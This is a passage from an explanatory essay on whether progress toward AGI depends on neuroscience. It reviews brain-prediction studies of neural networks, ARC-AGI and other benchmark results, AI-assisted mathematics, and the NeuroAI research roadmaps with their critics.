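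In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, including Schrimpf as a senior researcher, examined how the match develops during training. They tested eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at 34 points each over about 300 billion tokens of training. The brain data came from five datasets and covered the language network, a set of mostly left-hemisphere areas that respond much more to sentences than to strings of meaningless words.

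The brain scores hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply and peaked at around 8 billion, less than 3% of the way through training. After that they levelled off or fell slightly, in both small and large models. The scores rose as the models got better at grammar, such as telling a correct sentence from an incorrect one. The models' knowledge of the world and common-sense reasoning kept improving long after the scores had stopped rising.

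Next-word prediction and brain scores rose together only for about the first 2 billion tokens of training. AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared the models with the reading times of 180 people, who slow down at words they find hard to predict. This match also weakened later in training. The researchers attribute this to models becoming better than people at predicting the next word, so the words that are hard for people to predict are no longer the same ones that are hard for the models.

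*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) supports the link with grammar. The researchers found that, during training, a model starts to predict activity in the left hemisphere better than in the right at about the same time as it learns grammar. This advantage does not follow the model's skill at arithmetic. They found the same pattern in English, French and Chinese.

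Language models may continue to resemble the brain as they learn to reason. People with damage confined to the language network can often still reason and do mathematics, so the brain must do much of that work elsewhere. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities models learn later may match other brain areas, which their main tests did not cover. The Pythia models are also small and old by the standards of 2026, and their developers did not use reinforcement learning to train them to reason.

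### Why a high score can mislead

Networks can score well without any training. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that language models with random weights reached about half the score of trained ones. These untrained models scored highest when they combined information from several words and kept track of word positions. Some untrained convolutional networks also predict the visual cortex fairly well. A layer with random weights still responds differently to different inputs, and a linear map can pick out whichever differences happen to match the brain's. Part of any trained model's score therefore comes from its architecture and the flexibility of the map rather than from learning.

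In tests using language data, the way researchers split the data can also inflate scores. One widely used dataset contains short passages on 24 topics. If its sentences are split at random, the same passage can supply sentences for both fitting and testing, and the map can score well by identifying the passage. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that holding out whole topics halved trained models' scores. Feghhi and colleagues had already shown in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) that, with random splits, a trivial measure of how close together in time two sentences appeared predicted brain activity better than language models did. The near-perfect result from 2021 used this dataset and a random split, so it probably overstated the match.

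Ordinary text can also hide differences in how models and people represent meaning, because the choice of words usually conveys most of the meaning. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a brain-imaging study of sentences like "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which use the same words for different events. When meaning depended on word order, language models organised the sentences quite differently from people.

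Researchers can look for such differences with model metamers, which are inputs that produce nearly the same activity in a model although people perceive them as different. Jenelle Feather and colleagues started with noise and adjusted it until it produced almost the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image or sound did. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), they reported that people often could not recognise metamers made from a network's later layers at all, even though the network classified them correctly. A model's brain-prediction score was a poor guide to whether people could recognise its metamers. Brain-prediction tests miss this failure because they mostly use ordinary images, which rarely include metamers.

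A stricter test uses a model to control neurons. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, October 2026) describes how researchers used leading models to create images intended to produce precise levels of firing, then showed them to monkeys. Models that had seemed equally good at predicting neural activity gave different results. Success on this test is better evidence that a model and the brain share a mechanism than an ordinary prediction score is, because the model has to be right about images designed from its own predictions of how the neuron will respond.

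### Whether all good networks converge

A more optimistic view is that capable networks are approaching the same way of representing the world because they all learn from the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) and tested it by checking whether two networks agree about which items are similar. For example, if a vision network treats a photograph of a beach as similar to one of a harbour, a language model might do the same with their captions. They found that better language models agreed more with vision networks, even though the language models had trained only on text.

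If the hypothesis is true and brains are approaching the same representation, better networks should keep becoming more brain-like. The vision studies support only part of this. Gokce and colleagues found that very different architectures reached similar brain-prediction scores with enough training, and suggested that they were approaching a shared representation. But networks with different representations can get equal scores, just as two students can each answer half the questions on a test correctly but know different halves. The metamer results suggest that the representations do differ, because networks often could not recognise one another's metamers either. Agreement between language and vision networks was also low in absolute terms, at about 0.16 where 1 is complete agreement, and Huh and colleagues did not know whether to count that as strong.

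Networks may well be converging on some features that the brain lacks. Engineers train most of them with similar methods and similar internet data, which could make them converge without making them any more like brains.

### The dispute over foundation models of the brain

Some researchers now train large networks directly on brain recordings, the way developers train language models on text. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex that Andreas Tolias and colleagues at Stanford trained on recordings from mice watching action films. The twin can predict how the neurons will respond to new images. In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts human brain responses to complex stimuli, according to Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2*.

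A high score is less surprising for models trained on brain recordings, because matching those recordings was the aim of their training. When a network trained only to recognise objects predicts activity in the visual cortex, the match is a discovery, because nothing in its training required it.

In November 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in The Journal of Neuroscience whether such models will help explain the brain, and whether an explanation also requires a model of the body. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach.

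The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity* argues for using large models and vast amounts of data because the brain may be too complicated for the simple theories that scientists prefer. Some evidence also suggests that these models learn general facts about brains. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that they can apply what they have learned from one animal to another, which suggests that different brains share patterns of activity. Researchers have also used a model's description of individual neurons to distinguish as many as 11 types of excitatory cell. But the same essay doubts that anyone will be able to turn such a large model into an explanation people can understand.

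The Transmitter's *Trading places* makes the main objection, which is that a model that predicts brain recordings accurately could have learned either causes or mere correlations. For example, the drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches. A program might learn to use the headaches to predict that the symptoms have eased, but curing a headache with a painkiller would not bring the symptoms back. To find the cause, researchers have to change parts of the system and see which predictions still hold.

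One objection is that the models leave out the body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that a brain receives all its information through the senses and acts only through muscles and other organs, so the body shapes what the brain does. Recordings from an animal watching a screen capture little of this.

The models may be useful even if both objections are right. Researchers could try thousands of experiments on a digital twin and repeat only the most promising ones in animals. But prediction alone is not much help to an engineer hoping to borrow from the brain. A network that reproduces a mouse's neural activity does not show how the mouse learned to see, which the engineer would need to know to build a better learner.

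### What the scores imply about mechanism and dependence

Brain-prediction tests only partly support the claim that deep networks and brains have divergent mechanisms. The two share some information about images and sentences, well beyond the names of objects or the topics of passages. But recent, more capable networks resemble the brain little or no more than earlier ones did, and harder tests have found differences that the ordinary scores miss. The tests also compare only the results of learning. Two systems could learn by different rules and still represent an image in the same way, so even a perfect score would not show that the brain uses backpropagation.

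The plateau also makes it harder to use neuroscience to predict where engineering will go next. Among networks above about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, similarity to the visual cortex has been a poor guide to which ones perform better.

These results don't settle whether AGI depends on brain research. The vision results show that engineers could improve object recognition without making networks more brain-like, but the abilities that AI still lacks might require brain research. Rising brain-prediction scores would not have shown that AGI depends on it either, because the early networks became more brain-like even though their designers used no brain recordings.

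A more informative test is to change a model's similarity to the brain and measure how its abilities change. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) did this by training language models to lose their match with brain recordings while trying to preserve their ability to predict text. These models did worse on tests of linguistic skill than comparison models that kept the match. In many cases, training a model to match brain recordings also improved its linguistic skill. By contrast, when Gokce and colleagues trained a vision transformer partly on brain recordings, its average brain score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

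The language result is the best evidence here that brain data could help engineers. But it is far from showing that they need it, because the original models had gained both their language skill and their match with the brain from text alone.

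## ARC-AGI and other tests: whether deep learning is approaching general intelligence

Brain-prediction scores are a poor guide to how close deep learning is to general intelligence, because they levelled off while networks kept improving. Tests of ability measure this more directly. The most useful is ARC-AGI, because it is designed to measure how well a system learns something new, and its designer, François Chollet, has long criticised the idea that larger models would become generally intelligent. In 2019 he thought deep learning could not tackle the test. By December 2026, AI systems had solved more than 90% of the hidden puzzles in the second version, and the best model needed fewer moves than a typical person in the third version's games.

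None of the main methods behind these gains came from new findings about the brain. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But some leading models still often guess when they lack a fact, and models judge research proposals poorly. Deep learning is therefore advancing toward general intelligence, most clearly where a program can check the answer, but no test yet shows that it has reached general intelligence.

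### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence. A program may play chess well because its programmers gave it chess knowledge or it practised for millions of games. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet later co-founded to run his tests, says developers can "buy" skill in these ways.

Chollet defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula is:

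Intelligence = average over tasks of [generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knew about the task before training, and experience is what it learned in training. Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond those in training. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. The first had priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second had the same priors but needed experience of 1.1, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that solves each task.

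Chollet therefore built a test that requires few priors and little experience. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Chollet drew on psychology in designing the puzzles, which require only "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist and move as wholes. Research suggests that infants have this knowledge very early.

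In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. A version with single squares and invented positions might look like this:

- **First example:** Red is in column 2 and blue is in column 7 of the same row. Afterwards, red is in column 6.
- **Second example:** Red is in row 1 and blue is in row 5 of the same column. Afterwards, red is in row 4.
- **Test:** Red is in column 9 and blue is in column 3 of the same row.

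The rule "move red four squares to the right" fits only the first example. "Move red toward blue until they touch" fits both, so the answer is column 4. Remembering this rule would not help with another puzzle that involved, for example, a diagonal line rebounding off a wall.

Chollet warned that he had not shown that a high score on his test predicts ability elsewhere. He also warned that someone might find a shortcut that solved the puzzles without general intelligence.

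### The first two versions

For five years the results supported Chollet. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that the program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. It had no neural network and searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew much larger over the next few years, but those that answered without reasoning first still did poorly.

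Two methods raised scores on ARC-AGI in 2024. One was test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights on a puzzle's examples before it answers, and it raised the best competition score to 53.5%. The other was training models to reason at length. In December, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The best competition entry that year solved 24% of the puzzles at $0.20 each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Entries have to run offline on limited hardware, and commercial models did better. By March 2026, The Decoder described both versions as effectively saturated.

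The competition entries then caught up. In the results announced on December 4, 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Solving these puzzles therefore no longer requires a data centre, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost by a factor of more than a thousand.

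ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, but this is not an average person's score. For ARC-AGI-3, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A system that scores 90% may therefore do better than most individuals.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by playing. Most games take people a few minutes.

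The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, the program divides a typical person's number of actions by the AI's number and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25% for that level. If the AI needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an AI that matched people on the first level and then got stuck would score 1/15, or 6.7%.

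When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best verified score by July was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model would score only slightly less by playing just the first level of every game well. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly everything. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for it, because the result depended on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and stores its notes. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes after each move. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories.

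| Model, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December results | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December results | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December results | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which also lets it compare all companies' models under the same conditions. But the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, while a model in the standard harness loses its reasoning after every move. Preserving the reasoning also mattered more than doing a lot of it, since Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at its lowest reasoning setting.

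On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the typical person who finished the level, and on average it used about half as many. Before the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that AI would still need more actions than people even after it could finish the games. This failed prediction by the test's own designers is stronger evidence of progress than a high score alone.

Astra was much less cost-efficient. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. The electricity to power a human brain for the length of a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

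### Which methods raised the scores

The winning methods came from machine learning and software engineering. The best system of 2025 generated artificial puzzles to train on and also used test-time training. ARC Prize (2025) identified refinement loops, in which a program repeatedly checks and improves its own answer, as the year's main advance.

By 2026, the leading systems worked by testing and revising possible solutions. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on the one for ARC-AGI-3. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of a language model write programs that might transform the grids, test them on the examples, and pass them to another copy for revision. For ARC-AGI-3, each copy tries short batches of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the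 ideas it has ruled out. The model's weights do not change during a game. Frieder also compressed the model to fit the permitted hardware and trained some versions with reinforcement learning. He concluded that no single component explained the result.

Better memory alone could raise scores substantially. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that preserved GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning and compressed its long history. Astra went further and invented a shorthand for each game. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote small programs, such as a maze solver, and checked their predictions against what happened.

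In 2025, the Singapore company Sapient released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which it said was inspired by the brain. HRM combines a slow planning module with a fast working module, loosely modeled on how brain areas process information at different speeds. It had only 27 million weights and reportedly scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on hidden puzzles, it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 per puzzle, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

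ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM's two modules, which were modelled on the brain, contributed little to its score. An ordinary transformer of the same size, used in their place, came within about five percentage points of HRM's score, even though it had not been tuned and used less computation. Most of HRM's performance came from its refinement loop, which resembles an existing engineering method. One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

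Ideas from psychology have done slightly better. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a puzzle solver that has no neural network and is based partly on global workspace theory, which holds that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The solver reached 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, and 31.53% when combined with the winning network of 2025. The solver is very cheap to run, but both scores are far below the best results. Unlike the HRM researchers, Case and Danger did not compare versions with and without the borrowed theory.

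### Ten abilities and longer tasks

ARC-AGI tests a narrow set of abilities in great depth. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, covers a broad set in less depth. It gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 ten scores each, all out of ten, and adds them to get each model's total.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
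| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total doubled in under three years, but three of the ten scores did not change. The total can also hide a serious weakness, because a model could score 90% and still be unable to form any lasting memory of its work. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its 57% probably understates what current models can do, especially in reasoning.

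The research group METR tests AI models on tasks closer to ordinary work. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), it timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. It then fitted a curve to each model's results to estimate its time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

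At that pace, models would have reached tasks as long as an eight-hour working day in early 2027, but by late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, published in November 2026, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have clear goals and a reliable way to score the result, which many real jobs lack. An employee who has been in a job for a year also knows things about it that no test description contains.

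### New mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that models can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs.

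In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks such proofs draw on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, including planning, memory and exploration.

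These results are far beyond a well-educated adult's abilities, so they exceed what most definitions of AGI require in mathematics. But the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* report argued in March that reasoning models do well only where they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Mathematics meets these conditions better than almost any other field, partly because a mathematician can state the goal exactly and a computer can often check each step. The proofs therefore don't show how well models would do without them.

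### Confident errors and poor research judgement

Models are less reliable where answers are harder to check. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model may decline to answer. Of the questions a model does not answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining. In November 2026 the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%. At that rate, if the model failed to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly, it would have given wrong answers to about 24 and declined to answer the other 16.

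The rate differs greatly between developers. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both are large deep learning models, so the weakness looks more like a result of how companies train them than a limit of the technology. A model with a low rate is not necessarily knowledgeable, because one that declined every question would score 0%.

Judging research may be a harder problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices with experts' choices on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, where the task was to pick the better proposal in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. In November, Wang repeated the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near 50% and one scored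 below 50%.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would often score five points above or below 50%, so the change from August to November may be mostly chance. The experts' choices are also opinions, and later research might prove some wrong. Still, if research judgement improved along with mathematics, the newer models should have had a clear lead, and they did not. At least in this field, models that can prove a famous theorem apparently cannot yet reliably judge which questions are worth asking.

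### Training toward the test

A high score means less if developers trained the model on similar problems, and there is good evidence that some did. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles, the prompt showed grids of digits without explaining which colour each digit stood for, but the model's written reasoning used the right colours. Its training data must have included a lot of ARC data, whether or not Google intended this. A developer can also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train it on the successful attempts. This leaves the model much less to work out on a hidden puzzle.

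ARC-AGI-3 is better protected because its 110 hidden games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them. Results on the public games therefore deserve little weight. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on the public games by building a better harness (the system around the model), but ARC Prize had already shown that a program could score 100% by replaying a person's moves. In an earlier experiment, a harness built around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game but left it at 0% on another.

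Astra's score came from hidden games, so memorised solutions cannot explain it. However, its developers had almost six months after the launch to train on similar games, which may have helped. The mathematical results are stronger evidence against the objection, because developers cannot train a model on a proof that does not exist yet.

### Tests without a physical world

ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out most of what makes the real world difficult. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are closed-ended and deterministic. Every game has a fixed way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The games advance only when the player acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter. Players also don't have to handle physical objects, read other people's moods or decide which goals are worth pursuing.

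How much the lack of a body matters depends on the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues measure only cognitive abilities, so a system could meet their standard without a body. OpenAI's definition refers to most economically valuable work, much of which is physical, so on-screen tests could not show that a system meets it. Language models have begun to control robots, but they are much worse at this than at mathematics. Even if AGI requires a body, that would not show that AI needs brain research, because engineers could also work on physical skills with more data, better sensors and practice in simulation.

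### Whether many skills add up to generality

Chollet himself raises the deepest objection, which is that a company could train a system on one skill after another until it did well on every existing test, and the system might still fail at the next unfamiliar task. In July 2026 this seemed to be happening. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* contrasted the model's success in refuting a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős with its "scandalous" 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. But OpenAI soon tripled the score by changing two settings, so part of what looked like a missing ability was a poor way of running the model. Astra closed most of the remaining gap within two months.

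ARC-AGI-3 is a good but incomplete reply to the objection because it tests the learning of unfamiliar tasks instead of existing skills. Aguilera Briones warns that tests like ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle and not general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) similarly questions whether a model that produces the right grid in ARC-AGI-1 has learned a rule that it can reuse in closely related problems.

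The other gap is that ARC-AGI-3 measures only the actions a model takes inside a game, while Chollet's formula also counts everything the system brought to the task, including its training. Astra has had far more training than any person, so by his definition it could beat people at every game and still be less intelligent than they are. The foundation's own standard is the ability to acquire any skill as efficiently as people do. Astra has passed only the part of that standard that the games can test, so ARC Prize does not call it an AGI.

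ARC Prize has released a harder test each time AI caught up, which can look like moving the goalposts. Chollet gave a reasonable defence in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. As long as someone can still create such tasks, AI lacks something that people have. This defence may not cover the next version, ARC-AGI-4, which is planned for early 2027 and will test whether AI can come up with genuinely new ideas, according to Faisal. Most people find that hard too, so a model might fail the test without lacking any ability that most people have.

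## The NeuroAI proposal: the case that AI still needs brain research

By Chollet's criterion, AI becomes AGI when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Researchers in NeuroAI, the field that tries to improve AI with findings about the brain, list such tasks and expect biology to provide the solutions. They argue that AI needs far more data than a child and far more energy than a brain, stops learning when its training ends, and is clumsy in the physical world.

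These gaps are real but are weak evidence that AGI depends on brain research. The data and energy gaps mostly make AI more expensive. The lack of continual learning could stop a system from counting as AGI, and under some definitions so could clumsiness. But the methods that have done most to narrow each of the four gaps come mainly from engineering.

### The 2022 white paper

The best-known statement of the proposal is *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022; revised journal version, 2023), whose 27 authors include the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They argue that neuroscience has driven AI's main advances and can do so again. They accept that most machine learning research now proceeds independently of neuroscience, but call this a missed opportunity.

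The history in the NeuroAI proposal resembles the one in the DeepMind review and has similar weaknesses. The proposal cites the 1997 paper on dopamine as a source for reward learning, but that paper appeared after Tesauro's backgammon program had shown that the method worked. It also describes the attention used in neural networks as loosely inspired by attention in the brain, and cites three papers on vision. The latest, from 2015, adapted the mechanism Bahdanau had devised for translation a year earlier.

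Zador and colleagues also base their case on animals' abilities. In 2022 AI could beat anyone at chess, but no robot could fetch the chess set from a shelf, set up the pieces and play. No machine could build a nest or forage for berries. They quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that abstract reasoning is a recent trick that works only because much older skills of perception and movement support it. If so, the principles of intelligence are present in mice, which neuroscientists can study in detail, and once AI matched a mouse's skills, the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller.

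AI has since advanced in the opposite order. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without first acquiring the skills of a mouse. It may have learned some of what bodies teach from text written by people, but it did not need a body of its own. The white paper's judgement of language models is also out of date. It stated that no AI had passed the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character.

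### The embodied Turing test

Zador and colleagues thought that Turing's test put too much weight on language, so they proposed an "embodied Turing test" that compares how artificial systems and animals deal with the physical world. The task depends on the species, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees.

Researchers would make the tests harder in roughly the order that animals' abilities evolved. Nearly all animals, even worms, move toward food and away from threats. More complex animals also combine sight with smell, remember places, and weigh rewards against dangers. Worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates could serve as successive targets, because neuroscientists know a good deal about their circuits. Most of the work would use virtual animals in simulated environments, and engineers would later transfer the successful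 ones to robots. The tests would also check whether a system keeps learning throughout its life and applies old skills to new tasks.

Zador and colleagues suggest some principles that engineers could borrow. One is partial autonomy, in which low-level circuits keep working when higher ones send no instructions. Another is amortized control, in which a movement that first required slow planning becomes a fast reflex.

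The test is a sensible corrective to exams that only involve text. However, passing it doesn't require these principles. An engineer could train a virtual squirrel by trial and error without knowing anything about squirrels' brains, and success would count against the claim that such abilities need new principles from biology. The test is also a poor measure of AGI, since most people would fail the beaver version.

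### The 2026 roadmap

In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation brought about seventy researchers and programme managers together to plan the field's next steps. Five of them wrote an early report, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, and a longer paper with 31 authors followed in May. In this roadmap, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, identify three gaps: physical interaction, learning, and efficiency in both energy and data. They propose five principles to close them:

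- **Co-design of body and controller:** Springy tendons store and release energy, so the nervous system has less to control. Engineers usually design a robot's body and its software separately.
- **Prediction through interaction:** An infant first watches, then learns what its own actions cause, then experiments. Robots could follow the same sequence.
- **Learning at several speeds:** Some synapses change within seconds and others over hours, while chemicals such as dopamine control when and how much the brain learns.
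- **Hierarchical, distributed control:** Fast, safe responses run separately from slower, flexible ones.
- **Sparse, event-driven computation:** Neurons use most of their signalling energy when something changes, whereas most AI chips process everything at a fixed pace.

The roadmap makes a stronger historical claim than the white paper. It traces each of AI's major advances to "a specific neuroscience finding", yet acknowledges in its own list that Sutton and Barto formalised the reward signal independently of the dopamine recordings. It also states that perceptrons, convolutional networks and transformers all originated in academic research and that industry only scaled them up, but transformers came from Google, and convolutional networks were developed at a Japanese broadcaster and AT&T.

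Its forecast is more cautious. Zador and colleagues accept that scaling may continue to bring gains, and present their programme as preparation for when those gains stop, "whether the current paradigm plateaus in three years or in fifteen." They think scaling alone is unlikely to close the gaps. They may well be right, but that wouldn't show that AI needs brain research, because engineers also invent new designs, training methods and sensors.

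### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this objection in an online discussion soon after the white paper appeared. A commentator had suggested that the paper was a reason to doubt that extending existing systems would produce AGI. Christiano thought AGI might need something else, but saw no sign that this was becoming more likely. He argued that simple systems were improving with scale faster than almost all sceptics had expected, that examples of things models could not do were becoming more strained, and that the relative importance of existing insights from neuroscience had been "consistently decaying over time".

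Christiano also thought opinion among AI researchers was shifting toward extending existing systems. The commentator named several of the white paper's authors, including LeCun and Bengio, as counterexamples. Christiano replied that a view can become less common even if 27 people hold it. He cited a 2022 survey of language researchers in which about 17% thought scaling could solve practically any important problem in their field, and guessed that fewer than 5% would have thought so before 2018. But about 60% of those surveyed still expected ideas from linguistics or cognitive science to inspire one of the most influential systems of 2030. The commentator pointed out that some of the authors held senior positions at leading AI laboratories and could steer research toward the brain.

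Christiano had also noted that DeepMind promoted its links with neuroscience less than it once had. In Brain Inspired's *BI 193 Kim Stachenfeld*, the host made the same point to Stachenfeld, a DeepMind neuroscientist, and suggested that scaling had displaced the company's original mission of using the brain to build better AI.

NeuroAI researchers can accept the trend but explain it differently. If engineers stopped looking at the brain just as its study became productive, its influence would have declined through neglect. The 2026 roadmap cites the complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain and probes that record from thousands of neurons at once. Christiano agreed that more detailed measurements might yield different, more useful insights, and his trend can't rule this out because it covers only insights that already existed. Four years later, though, his remark about strained examples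 looks right for language, mathematics and unfamiliar games, and only partly right for the gaps described below.

### Data: a child's words and a model's tokens

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so fewer than 100 million by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is more than 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by that age.

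The comparison leaves out everything else a child takes in. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that about two million optic nerve fibres each carry around one byte a second. That makes about 10¹⁴ bytes, similar to the amount of text used to train a large language model. But blind children also learn to talk, so vision can't account for the whole difference.

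Zador and colleagues stress that evolution has left animals with many skills that are present at birth or quickly acquired. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to list the strengths of 100 trillion synapses, so it must contain compact rules rather than a copy of a trained network. Adam Marblestone, who signed the white paper and once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team, thinks the most important of these rules define what the brain finds rewarding. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he argues that the brain's advantage lies in its reward functions and not in its architecture. If he is right, engineers might need to know how genes specify an abstract reward, such as the approval of other people, and that would take new biological research.

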